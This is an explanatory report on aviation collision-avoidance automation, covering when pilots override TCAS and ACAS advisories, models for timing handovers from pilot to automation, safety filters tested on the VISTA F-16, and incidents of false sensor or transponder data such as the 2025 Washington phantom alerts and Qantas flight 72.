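The pilots in Rorie and Fern's simulation followed 225 of 235 RAs and had a good reason for most of their refusals. In nine of the ten refusals, the RA told them to fly towards a second, nearby aircraft that had no transponder. The pilots could see it on their radar display, but TCAS II could not detect it. Six times they manoeuvred in the opposite direction, and three times they did not climb or descend. A drone that automatically obeyed TCAS II would have flown towards the second aircraft.

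This is a strong argument for an override when the collision avoidance system has less information than the pilot, but it applies less to ACAS Xu, which also uses the radar. The encounters were designed to create this conflict, so they do not show how often it would happen in service.

### Automatic manoeuvres in a simulator

In 2023, Smith and colleagues tested automatic RAs from ACAS Xr with 12 helicopter pilots. The pilots sat in the simulated cockpit of an electric air taxi flying at 120 knots over the San Francisco Bay Area. Each flew ten encounters with manual RAs and ten with automatic ones, and in both had to ignore the well-clear alerts that came before the RAs. In ten more encounters, they responded to those alerts manually.

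| | Pilot flew the RA | Automation flew the RA | Pilot responded to the early alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Response time | 2.1 seconds on average | Within 1 second | 3.9 seconds on average |
| Encounters that lost well clear | 65 | 68 | 9 |
| NMACs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average change of heading | 95 degrees | 83 degrees | 70 degrees |

Acting early made far more difference than automating the response to the resolution advisory. The automation started turning about a second before the pilots did, but the pilots turned faster and finished about four seconds earlier.

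The result probably understates how much automation would help a remote pilot. These pilots were on board, so there was no link delay, and they knew that an RA would come every few minutes. Smith and colleagues think the response times are about the fastest anyone could expect with these controls. A pilot surprised after hours of uneventful flight would probably take longer to respond.

Pilots stopped the automatic manoeuvre in eight of the 120 encounters, most often because the aircraft was getting too close to the ground. This version of ACAS Xr had no terrain data. Nine of the 12 pilots also complained that turn RAs lasted too long, changed too often or were too large. The target turn averaged about 64 degrees at first, but had grown to more than 110 by the end. Only a small majority of the pilots, seven to five, preferred automatic RAs to manual ones.

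### Automatic manoeuvres in flight

NASA then tested ACAS Xr in real helicopters over Long Island Sound in October 2023, with the manufacturer Sikorsky and the US defence research agency DARPA. A modified Sikorsky S-76B carried ACAS Xr, and a larger S-70 acted as the intruder. Rorie and Smith, in *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, describe 33 planned encounters, one of which they had to drop. Both aircraft had pilots on board, and the planned paths kept the helicopters apart even if nobody manoeuvred.

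About a dozen encounters used automatic RAs. NASA's software turned each RA into a flight path and sent it to the helicopter's computer within one second. The pilots never overrode an RA, and there were no NMACs. But at the simulator's override rate of 7%, we would expect only about one override in a dozen encounters, so seeing none is weak evidence that the system had improved. The helicopters also stayed above 1,500 feet, which removed the most common reason for overriding.

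The flights did reveal several faults:

- When ACAS Xr cancelled the turn in a blended RA, the automation kept turning until the pilot noticed. The engineers quickly found a fix.
- One RA turned the helicopter through 122 degrees, for part of the time in the same direction as the intruder.
- In two encounters, the RA changed from a climb to a level-off and back to a climb, although the pilots thought the aircraft were still too close to level off.
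- In a head-on encounter, ACAS Xr told the helicopter to descend and then to level off while the intruder was still descending towards its altitude. The test conductor stopped the run.

A remote pilot might have missed the first fault or noticed it late. Rorie and Smith suggest that the pilots accepted the poor RAs partly because they could see the other helicopter and knew they were in a controlled test. A remote pilot would not have that view of the other helicopter.

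Manual response times depended heavily on workload. At 90 knots, pilots took an average of two seconds to begin responding to RAs in the mode for crewed aircraft, although this average comes from only two encounters. At 20 knots, when they also had to set up the encounter by hand, they took nearly seven seconds. They had to speed up as well as turn or climb, but there was no spoken alert for speeding up. The researchers had not automated RAs at this speed, where automation might have helped most.

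The pilots also thought that RAs under the smaller airport zone came too late. The aircraft passed an average of only about 550 feet apart horizontally, though more than 500 feet apart vertically. An automatic response would work better with such a small margin, but the pilot would have less time to step in if the RA were wrong.

### How long can an aircraft wait for its pilot?

An aircraft that acts at once may ignore a good command that is already on its way. Tabassum and Bai designed a system that works out how long the aircraft can safely wait. Like ACAS X, it treats the encounter as a Markov decision process, but with only two actions: wait another second, or let the onboard DAA system manoeuvre. Manoeuvring scores zero, and waiting scores:

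*1 − the smaller of (1,220 ÷ horizontal miss distance) and (122 ÷ height difference)*

The distances are in metres, and the two constants are roughly 4,000 and 400 feet. If the aircraft will pass 2,440 metres apart horizontally, waiting scores at least 0.5, however close they are in height. If the horizontal and vertical distances are both below their constants, the score is negative and manoeuvring is better. The calculation also accounts for how the intruder might change speed, turn, climb or descend in the following seconds.

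The resulting map gives a waiting time for each position and motion of the intruder. The system calculates each time by averaging how long the possible paths to a loss of well clear take, weighted by their likelihood. Most times are between five and ten seconds. They are shorter when the aircraft meet head-on than when the intruder approaches from behind.

If no command has arrived, the aircraft keeps waiting as long as the map gives it at least four seconds and a separate check predicts no loss of well clear. Otherwise the onboard system takes over. If a late command arrives and is still safe, the aircraft follows it. If it is no longer safe, the system blends the pilot's choice with its own:

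1. It looks for a safe manoeuvre in the direction the pilot chose. A gentle right turn might become a sharper one.
2. If there is none, it looks for one in the same plane, such as a left turn instead of a right turn.
3. If that also fails, it takes any safe manoeuvre.

Tabassum and Bai tested the design on 10,000 simulated encounters of four minutes each, with a computer model in place of the pilot. The table compares the results when the delay varied around an average of about five seconds.

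| | Without waiting | With the map and blending |
|---|---|---|
| Times the onboard system took over because no command had arrived | 87,153 | 10,278 |
| Times it overrode a command that had arrived | 7,564 | 0 |
| Pilot commands received | 793,529 | 921,993 |
| NMACs | 0 | 0 |

The pilot model had much more influence over the manoeuvre, and 84% of blended commands kept both its plane and its direction. But no NMACs occurred with or without waiting, so the simulations do not show that the map made flying safer. A fixed wait of five seconds also reduced takeovers by 88% when the delay was always five seconds. The map's advantage is that it does not require knowing the delay in advance.

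Waiting may have slightly reduced safety. Tabassum and Bai report that fewer encounters lost well clear with the map and a varying delay than in any other condition, yet the estimated probability of losing it was 19% higher than without waiting. Both can be true because the probability counts moments in time, so the losses may have been fewer but longer. Tabassum and Bai rate the risk as "remote" in both cases, but the rating means little because they calculated the hourly figure by dividing a proportion by the total simulated flight time. A longer simulation would have made the same system look safer.

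The case for waiting therefore depends on whether the pilot has information the aircraft lacks, as in the encounters with an undetected second aircraft. The simulations did not test this because each had only one intruder and a simulated pilot.

### Getting back to the route

Returning to the planned route can cause a new conflict. In the 2023 simulator study, the four most serious losses of well clear all happened because pilots turned back too early. In Rorie and Fern's study, the same mistake caused one of the three losses in encounters with full warning time.

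Smith and colleagues also tested an automatic return. After the "clear of conflict" message, the system waited until the display showed no more well-clear guidance, then switched the autopilot back on five seconds later. Pilots stopped the return in 14 of 120 encounters, compared with eight for the automatic RA. They usually stopped the return because the autopilot was about to fly a full circle to rejoin the route, which could take the aircraft back towards the intruder. Waiting for the guidance to clear did not establish that the return path was safe.

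A remote pilot may follow an RA without air traffic control's permission but needs approval to return to course, and cannot fly the return if the link has failed. In the Dutch simulations, controllers preferred the drone to return automatically to the altitude already approved for a lost link. This made further conflicts less likely and reduced the controllers' workload.

Stroeve and colleagues simulated pairs of drones with ACAS Xu and found that some pairs swung back and forth without managing to pass each other. This depended on the angle of the encounter and on how the simulated pilots responded. They recommend that DAA systems also guide the aircraft back to its route without causing new conflicts.

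### Still at the prototype stage

The standards body RTCA published the ACAS Xu standard in December 2020, according to sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021). The FAA has accepted standards for certifying detect-and-avoid equipment, but Bleakley and Sunil wrote that no certified system was yet available.

In April 2026, Aerospace Testing International reported that Reliable Robotics, a developer of uncrewed aircraft, had completed detect-and-avoid (DAA) flight tests for the FAA. The tests included planned encounters around Hollister Municipal Airport in California and used prototype ACAS X hardware. They confirmed that the alerts and guidance change as an aircraft moves between en-route airspace and the area around an airport. RTCA committees will use the data to check the next set of standards.

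The system is meant to help a remote pilot avoid traffic, and the article does not mention automatic manoeuvres. NASA tested automatic manoeuvres in helicopter flights, but with pilots on board. In *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS*, Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues (2024) say the next step is to repeat similar encounters with uncrewed aircraft that carry their own detect-and-avoid (DAA) sensors.

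## How can a system work out when control should pass or be shared?

A system can weigh the harm of taking a decision away from the pilot against the risk of waiting for the pilot to make it. If each second of delay is more dangerous than the last, it is often best for the system to give the pilot a limited time to decide and then act itself. A system can also leave the pilot flying and alter only the commands that would break a safety limit. Researchers tested this kind of filter on an F-16 in September 2024, but only against fixed limits such as a minimum altitude, not against other aircraft.

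### Planning the handover in advance

Scerri and colleagues saw simple handovers fail in their office assistant, the program that rescheduled meetings for a research group. The first version learned when to ask its user for a decision, but then waited indefinitely for the answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute time limit, after which the program decided for itself. It then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. On another occasion it delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

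A fixed limit works if the program's decision is likely to be nearly as good as the user's, but not if the program could easily make a serious mistake. The researchers therefore replaced it with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of handovers. For example, under H(5)A the human has five minutes to decide, and then the automation decides. A strategy can also include a step that delays the deadline, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes.

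To compare strategies, the program estimates how good each party's decision would be, how likely the human is to respond at each moment, and how much delay costs. If the automation waits until time *T* and then acts, the expected value is:

*V(T) = Σ p(t) × [Q_human − W(t)] + P(no response by T) × [Q_auto − W(T)]*

The sum covers every moment *t* before *T*. *p(t)* is the probability that the human responds at that moment, *Q* is the expected quality of a decision, and *W* is the penalty for waiting. The best strategy uses the *T* that gives the highest value. In one of the researchers' calculations, for a small meeting with the user in the office, acting immediately scored 14.8, waiting indefinitely scored −277, and waiting for a while before acting scored 41.9.

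Scerri and colleagues also showed that a time limit is not always useful. If the human is equally likely to respond at every moment and the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate, a system that was right to give the human control at the start should never take it back, because the expected benefit of waiting another minute stays the same. A time limit makes sense if each extra moment of delay does more harm than the last, as it does before a collision.

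### An illustrative encounter

As an example with invented numbers, suppose pilots' response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five seconds. About 63% of pilots respond within five seconds, 86% within ten and 95% within 15. However long a pilot has gone without responding, the chance of a response in the next second stays the same.

Suppose also that the pilot and the automation would fly the same escape, which always fails if it begins with no time left. The chance of failure halves with every two extra seconds, so the escape fails half the time with two seconds left and a quarter of the time with four.

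A collision costs 1. Each takeover also has a cost, because some takeovers are needless. If a needless takeover costs 0.02 and half of all takeovers are needless, the average cost is 0.01. Waiting increases the risk of collision but gives the pilot a chance to make the takeover unnecessary. The automation should therefore take over as soon as:

*added collision risk per second > average takeover cost ÷ mean response time*

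With a takeover penalty of 0.01 and a mean response time of five seconds, the threshold is 0.2 percentage points per second. The encounter reaches this threshold 14.9 seconds before the last moment when escape is possible. If the alert comes with 25 seconds left, the automation should wait about ten seconds before taking over.

| Plan | Takeovers per 1,000 encounters | Collisions per 1,000 encounters | Total cost |
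|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1,000 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Wait 5 seconds | 368 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Wait 10 seconds | 135 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Wait 15 seconds | 50 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Never act | 0 | 15.7 | 15.7 |

Waiting ten seconds has the lowest total penalty, but it leads to about nine times as many collisions as acting at once. It is the best plan only for someone who accepts that a takeover is, on average, one-hundredth as bad as a collision. The next table shows how the best waiting time changes with that judgement and the time available.

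| Time left at the alert | Takeover cost 0.001 | Takeover cost 0.01 | Takeover cost 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | Wait 3.5 seconds | Wait 10.1 seconds | Wait 16.8 seconds |
| 20 seconds | Act at once | Wait 5.1 seconds | Wait 11.8 seconds |
| 10 seconds | Act at once | Act at once | Wait 1.8 seconds |

For a given penalty on taking over, the best moment to do so depends on the time left before the collision, so a fixed delay after the alert would be too short in some encounters and too long in others. Both Auto ACAS and Tabassum and Bai's wait-time map for uncrewed aircraft avoid a fixed delay by predicting how the encounter will develop.

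How much a takeover disrupts the pilot also helps explain why different aircraft need different rules. A needless takeover in a dogfight ruins the pilot's manoeuvre, so Auto ACAS waits until almost the last moment. With the Airbus function AP/FD TCAS, the autopilot is already flying when the resolution advisory (RA) arrives. Letting it fly the RA interferes little with what the pilot is doing, so it can start without waiting.

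Giving the pilot more time to respond can also help. If a gentle early manoeuvre turned a 20-second encounter into a 25-second one, the automation could wait 10.1 seconds instead of 5.1 at the middle takeover cost, and the share of pilots who respond before the takeover would rise from 64% to 87%. Scerri and colleagues found that extra time helps most when the chance of a response is neither very low nor very high, because a person who is very unlikely to answer will probably not use it and one who answers quickly does not need it.

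Like the pilot model in the ACAS X prototype, the example has the weakness that a long silence does not make a response any less likely. Suppose instead that one pilot in ten has lost consciousness. After ten seconds without a response, the probability that the pilot is unconscious has risen to about 45%. Further waiting is then less useful, so the automation should act sooner. But the automation cannot tell from silence alone whether the pilot is unconscious or deliberately holding course. If the pilot is deliberately holding course, a takeover is more likely to be needless, so the automation should wait longer.

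### Should the pilot always have the final say?

The calculation assumes that the automation may take over without permission. The researchers Charles Billings and David Woods argued for human-centred automation, in which a person always keeps final authority. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, disagrees. He thinks qualitative arguments cannot settle the question, and uses experiments, simulations and mathematical models to study who should have authority in particular situations.

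Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten-level scale helps make the disagreement precise. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out the action if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. Human-centred automation goes no higher than level 5. Inagaki puts TCAS II at level 4, and Auto GCAS at level 6 when the pilot does not respond to its warning.

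Inagaki and his colleagues added a level 6.5, at which the computer announces what it is going to do and immediately does it. This level is meant for emergencies in which the pilot has no time to veto a manoeuvre but could be confused by an unexplained one.

Inagaki's most detailed example is an engine failure during takeoff. The pilot has only a second or two to decide whether to stop, which the rule requires if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, or to continue, which it requires once the aircraft has reached V1. Inagaki's mathematical model allows for false engine alarms and for pilots who misunderstand the situation. Inagaki (2005) reports in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority well below V1. Close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether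 the engine has failed. Between these speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances.

Inagaki also cites William Rouse's argument that people who most need help have the least attention to spare for requesting it. The experiments he reviews give mixed results. In one, choosing when to turn on the automation helped people manage resources more efficiently. In another, giving people this choice worked less well when workload could rise suddenly. In a third, tired people were less likely to turn on the automation even when they were supposed to. A sudden collision threat is closer to the last two situations, but these were laboratory tasks.

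Supporters of human authority also have good arguments. Designers cannot foresee every situation, so someone present must be able to deal with the ones they missed. Computers can also fail, and watching for failures adds to the pilot's work.

The Aerospace America article *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* reports her concern about a gap between authority and responsibility in current aviation rules. Giving automation the final say could widen that gap if the pilot were still responsible for the result.

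Inagaki replies that people can consent in advance. If a pilot has already approved certain life-saving actions, the automation can take them in an emergency without asking again. Scerri and colleagues similarly let users set rules for the office assistant. Users could forbid it from acting alone in certain situations or require it to take particular actions, and the program chose the best strategy within those rules. This leaves people with authority over the rules, but not over each decision.

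Prior consent does not settle what should happen if the pilot resists after the manoeuvre begins. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the autopilot's go-around mode, which abandons a landing and climbs. The pilot kept trying to descend without correctly cancelling the mode, and the autopilot treated the force on the controls as a disturbance and countered it by adjusting the stabiliser to climb. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

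This is a strong reason to let the pilot stop a manoeuvre even if the automation can start it without permission, as with Auto GCAS. That arrangement breaks the strict rule that a person must approve every action, but preserves much of what the rule is meant to protect. Its weakness is that a confused pilot may stop a correct manoeuvre.

### Limiting a command instead of taking over

Auto GCAS and Auto ACAS are examples of run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the actions of a pilot or a complex control program and intervenes when safety is at risk. Both switch control from the pilot to an automatic escape maneuver. A filter instead adjusts the pilot's command continuously, and only as much as necessary.

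One way to build such a filter is with a control barrier function, a mathematical measure of how much safety margin remains. Engineers call it *h*. It is positive when the aircraft is inside the safe region and zero at the limit. The filter allows a command only if:

*rate of change of h ≥ −α × h*

The constant *α* sets how quickly the margin may shrink. Suppose *h* is the height above a minimum altitude and *α* is 0.1 per second. At 1,000 feet above the minimum, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second. At 300 feet the limit is 30 feet per second, and at the minimum altitude the aircraft may not descend at all.

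The filter then looks for the allowed command *u* that is closest to the pilot's command:

*minimise (u − u_pilot)², subject to rate of change of h ≥ −α × h*

If the pilot's command is allowed, the filter does not change it. A pilot descending at 60 feet per second would notice nothing until the aircraft was 600 feet above the minimum. Below that, the filter would gradually slow the descent. It would not affect a command to climb.

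This example assumes that the pilot controls the rate of descent directly. A real aircraft needs time to pull out of a dive, so its safety margin has to account for where it will be several seconds later.

Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, tested a filter of this kind in a simulator. Twenty-eight participants, none of them acting as pilots, identified ships while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. The filter let the automated pilot keep clear of armed ships by itself, whereas participants had to redirect it when there was no filter. When there were many ships, the filter greatly reduced damage to the aircraft, although missions took longer.

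In a few runs, however, the filter could not find a command that met all the limits. This could happen when the danger zones of several ships overlapped or closed in on the aircraft. The filter gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on into danger unless the participant redirected it, which some participants did not do.

Participants may also have been less aware of the situation with the filter. Under high workload, 44.4% correctly answered a question about the situation when they had the filter, compared with 70.3% without it. Some of the difference may be due to the questions, which were not the same. With the filter, participants had to identify the emptiest quarter of the search area. Without it, they had to estimate the number of red targets, and an answer within one of the true number counted as correct.

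### The VISTA flight tests

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes a filter called Guardrails and its tests on VISTA, the modified F-16 that US researchers also used to test Auto ACAS. The aircraft flew 14 test scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. The researchers believe these were the first tests of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

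Guardrails does not solve the minimisation above, because the calculation becomes too demanding with a detailed aircraft model. Instead, it keeps predicting what would happen if it immediately flew a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It finds the smallest safety margin along that predicted path and uses it to mix two commands:

*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command*

*λ = e^(−β × margin)*

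When the margin is large, *λ* is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control. As the margin shrinks to zero, *λ* rises to 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over. The constant *β* sets how sharply *λ* rises. For example, if the pilot commands a left roll of 40 degrees per second, the backup manoeuvre calls for a right roll of 20 degrees per second, and *λ* is 0.75, the aircraft receives a command to roll right at 5 degrees per second.

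The test pilots deliberately tried to break the limits.

| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled back hard to demand far more than 4 g | The force went over the limit by a fraction of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the upper limit, then descend through the lower one | The aircraft stayed within both limits but moved gently up and down near them |
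| A boundary on the map | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary and kept it there |
| The boundary and a minimum altitude | Approached both in a shallow dive | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up, staying within both limits |
| The boundary, a minimum altitude and g limits | Tried repeatedly to break them, for ten minutes in one run | The aircraft stayed inside the boundary and above the minimum altitude, with small g overshoots |

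The aircraft stayed within every altitude and position limit, even when the pilot was working against the filter. The g results are weaker evidence for the method, because Guardrails simply capped the g command. The overshoots occurred because the real aircraft did not respond exactly as the model predicted.

The pilot kept some control throughout the altitude test and quickly regained the rest after turning away from the limit. At the map boundary, however, *λ* stayed close to 1 while the pilot tried to roll towards the boundary. The pilot had hardly any control over the roll for about 25 seconds, so the result was much like a full takeover.

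The researchers adjusted the backup turn using pilots' feedback on how it felt, but they report no pilot ratings or comments on the test flights. The results therefore show that Guardrails can enforce limits, but not whether pilots find it acceptable. The researchers list avoiding other aircraft as future work.

### Switching or filtering?

A switch is easier for pilots to predict if it always triggers the same escape, as Auto GCAS does. A filter smoothly changes how the aircraft responds to the same stick movement as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who keeps pushing may set up an oscillation, as in the VISTA altitude test. The researchers could reduce the oscillation by taking more control from the pilot near the limit, which would make the filter behave more like a switch.

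Filtering also makes it harder to know who is in control. A switch passes control at a definite moment, whereas guardrails can supply a tenth of the command, then half, then nearly all of it.

Inagaki describes how automation's help can be dangerous when pilots don't notice it. In 1985, a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine near San Francisco, and the autopilot compensated by lowering a wing. The pilots were concentrating on their falling airspeed and did not notice. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and dived about 32,000 feet before the captain recovered control. A filter should therefore show pilots how much it is changing their commands, for example through a display or through force on the stick.

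Both methods need an accurate model of the aircraft, Auto ACAS to predict its escape and Guardrails to predict its backup turn. The Guardrails model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind and changes in airspeed. VISTA lost speed rapidly in some tests, so the researchers suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and on its angle to the airflow. A filter can correct small errors because it recalculates continuously, but the mathematical guarantee applies to the real aircraft only as far as the model matches it.

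Avoiding another aircraft adds a source of error, because the other aircraft can turn. The filter would need a wider margin to allow for this, so it would start changing the pilot's commands earlier. That would be a serious drawback in air combat training, where a late switch works better. A filter is more useful at a fixed limit, such as a minimum altitude or the edge of restricted airspace, where a pilot may want to fly along the limit for minutes without losing control to an escape manoeuvre.

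## What happens when the automation acts on false information?

Automation that receives false data can fly an unnecessary manoeuvre or instruct a pilot to fly one. The known cases in collision avoidance have done little harm. Near Washington in March 2025, crews descended or abandoned landings to avoid an aircraft that did not exist, and none came too close to real traffic. The greater danger is that crews who receive repeated false alerts will switch off the instructions, as most did in a simulator experiment. False sensor data has done far more harm where automation moves the controls itself, leading to at least 119 injuries on a Qantas Airbus in 2008 and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

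### An aircraft that was not there

On the morning of 1 March 2025, TCAS II warned several crews approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport that another aircraft was just above them. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from radio recordings and from the messages that aircraft broadcast during a resolution advisory (RA). It identifies ten aircraft that were affected over about three hours. Two crews received only traffic advisories (TAs). The other eight received RAs to descend, and three of those eight abandoned their landings.

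Nobody saw the intruder, although the weather was good enough for some crews to approach by sight, and it did not appear on the controllers' radar. The crews still had to treat the RAs as real. "We had to dive a little bit," one pilot said (The Washington Times, 2025). According to OPSGROUP, an association for flight operations staff, all the crews followed the correct procedures and kept a safe distance from other traffic.

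Two pilots reported a height of about 1,200 feet when they received the RA. An aircraft on a normal approach descends at roughly 700 feet per minute, but a standard descend RA calls for 1,500. A crew that followed it would lose 500 feet in 20 seconds instead of about 230. A ground proximity warning would have taken priority over the RA, but a false RA is still more dangerous at that height than in cruise.

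Hoag and Sirigu, in *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, analysed the same morning for Aireon, a company that tracks aircraft by satellite. The area normally has fewer than three RAs a month. In every case that morning, the intruder's reported altitude was exactly 2,300 feet, whatever the height of the approaching aircraft. This constant altitude rules out one common fault, in which TCAS mistakes its own aircraft's signal for an intruder, because the false altitude would have changed as the aircraft descended. The intruder also sent only basic transponder replies, with no ADS-B reports or unique address.

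### Who sent the signal?

The FAA analysed radio transmissions in the area and traced the alerts to equipment for detecting or stopping drones, which the US Secret Service had activated at a nearby military site. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) described the FAA's findings in a letter to the two departments responsible. The FAA had approved the equipment for a particular frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring frequencies, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits and without giving notice. The Democrats reported ten RAs, two more than Longo and colleagues found, possibly because their count covers the whole first week of March and includes Coast Guard aircraft.

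At a Senate hearing reported by FlightGlobal, Senator Ted Cruz blamed the false alerts on counter-drone testing by the Secret Service and the Navy, and said the FAA had warned both against using that frequency band. The acting head of the FAA confirmed this account. Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied running any such tests that day. The denial does not necessarily contradict the FAA's finding, since the Secret Service could have been using the equipment against a suspected drone instead of testing it, and House members asked in their letter which it was.

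Longo and colleagues suspect a deliberate attack. They rule out a fault in the aircraft, because airliners from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, all showed the same false intruder. They also found that no single fixed point fits the distances TCAS measured from each aircraft, so the intruder seemed to be moving with the traffic. Since nobody could see it, they conclude that a transmitter on the ground was probably sending replies that made it appear closer than it was.

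That is good evidence that the replies were false, but it does not show that anyone meant to endanger the aircraft. Longo and colleagues say a counter-drone system could in principle work this way, creating false traffic to keep aircraft out of a protected area. The FAA's explanation is stronger because it rests on measurements of the transmissions and identifies specific equipment. In February 2026, *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (Shepardson, 2026) still attributed the alerts to counter-drone testing.

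### Can someone trigger an advisory on purpose?

TCAS II cannot check who sent a transponder reply, because transponders do not encrypt or sign their messages. The University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners* describes how researchers in Italy and Switzerland exploited this in a laboratory to trigger false alerts on certified airliner equipment.

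The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an advisory about the problem in January 2025, less than six weeks before the Washington alerts. OPSGROUP's account describes two weaknesses. An attacker could make false aircraft appear, and there is no fix for this in existing TCAS equipment. An attacker could also pretend to be a ground station and lower the system's sensitivity until it gave no RAs at all. CISA rated this second weakness more severe, but airlines can prevent it by fitting newer transponders or ACAS X, and there is no sign that anyone has exploited it in flight. A crew might find it harder to notice than a false alert, because nothing would happen until a real aircraft came close.

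ACAS X can still react to aircraft that do not exist. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) found that, in simulations, false signals triggered an alert in 44% of runs and moved the aircraft an average of 590 feet from its path. The attacker could not steer the aircraft at will. But controllers often separate aircraft by only 1,000 feet vertically, so an average deviation towards the next occupied level would leave about 400 feet between the two aircraft.

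ACAS X checks an ADS-B position against a transponder reply, which is little help when the reply itself is false. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists other possible checks. Several ground receivers could locate the signal's source, a camera could check for the aircraft, or software could test whether its apparent path was physically possible. Each check could also reject a real intruder by mistake, for example if cloud hid it from the camera.

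### Most pilots switched the instructions off

In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested how pilots respond to repeated false alerts. Thirty qualified Airbus A320 pilots flew a simulator in which as many as ten false aircraft approached during one flight. All but one pilot followed every RA while TCAS was in its normal mode, but 26 of the 30 eventually left that mode. Those who chose TA-only, which gives warnings but no instructions, did so after an average of 4.5 RAs. Some of them later selected standby, which stops TCAS from detecting traffic, and two pilots went straight to standby.

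| Final TCAS setting | Pilots | Continued the flight normally | Took extra avoiding action | Returned to the departure airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with RAs | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| TA-only | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Standby | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Most pilots had worked out that the traffic was false because the controllers could not see it, it moved strangely, and some pilots said they normally had at most one RA a year. Many then decided that the work of responding to every alert was worse than losing the protection. Three of the four who kept the normal mode also thought the alerts were false, but considered turning off the RAs too risky. The fourth did not know how to change the setting in the simulator.

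The choice was understandable, because steep climbs and descents can injure people in the cabin, and each false manoeuvre could take the aircraft towards real traffic. However, an aircraft in TA-only mode counts as unequipped, so when it meets another aircraft with TCAS, the system cuts the modelled collision risk 8-fold instead of 62-fold. One crew's switch therefore makes a collision nearly eight times as likely. If both crews switch, neither gets any RAs.

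Each pilot in the experiment received repeated false alerts, whereas at Washington they were spread over many crews. The experiment therefore shows what may happen during a sustained attack or a persistent fault, but is weaker evidence of how a crew would respond to a single false RA. The effect does not seem limited to TCAS. When the same pilots received a false ground proximity warning on approach, 20 abandoned the landing, and 11 of those switched the warning system off before trying again.

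Letting the autopilot fly the RAs would reduce the pilot's work, so some crews might put up with false alerts for longer. But the aircraft would still climb and descend for no reason, and the crew would still have to select TA-only to stop it from responding to the next false alert.

### Qantas flight 72: a gap in the voting

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. The A330's flight control computers can lower the nose without a command from the pilots if the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes so large that the wing could stall and lose lift. The computers lowered the nose twice that day, although the angle was normal.

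The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the manoeuvres to one of three units that supply flight data (*In-flight upset*, 2011). The faulty unit had started sending brief false values, or spikes, probably because it was attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another. It marked some of its data as invalid, but not the angle of attack. The other two units worked normally throughout.

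With three sources, designers usually take the middle value, so that one false reading has no effect. Airbus did not do this for the angle of attack because two of the three sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could give the same wrong reading, and the middle value would be wrong too. The computers instead averaged the reading from the left sensor with one from the right. If either differed too much from the middle value, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next pair of readings without checking them against the third.

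This worked for a single short spike that ended before the 1.2 seconds had passed, but failed if another spike was present at the end of that time. In the ATSB's reconstruction, the left reading was then 50.6 degrees and the right one 2.3, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees and responded as if the aircraft were about to stall.

The computers moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. Four of those degrees came from stall protection and six from a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but for about 1.8 seconds it had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. Less than three minutes later the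 computers lowered the nose again, less sharply, and the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

The pilots had little chance of understanding the cause. Two minutes before the first dive, the autopilot had disconnected and contradictory stall and overspeed warnings had begun to sound. The captain noticed his speed and altitude readings fluctuating and flew by other instruments. But the crew received no message indicating a flight control problem, and no instruction to switch off the faulty unit's air data. Later they switched off one of the flight control computers, on advice from the airline's engineers, but the false warnings continued. They flew by hand for the rest of the flight and landed at Learmonth 50 minutes after the first dive.

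Other parts of the design limited the harm. The computers detected inconsistencies in their own commands, and during the second dive they changed to a simpler mode without stall protection, which prevented another dive as steep as the first. The pitch-up function works only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up, so it could not have acted just before landing. Below 500 feet, stall protection waits two seconds before it acts, which gives the computers time to reject a sensor whose reading stays wrong for more than one second. The ATSB concluded that the flaw was very unlikely to have caused the loss of an aircraft.

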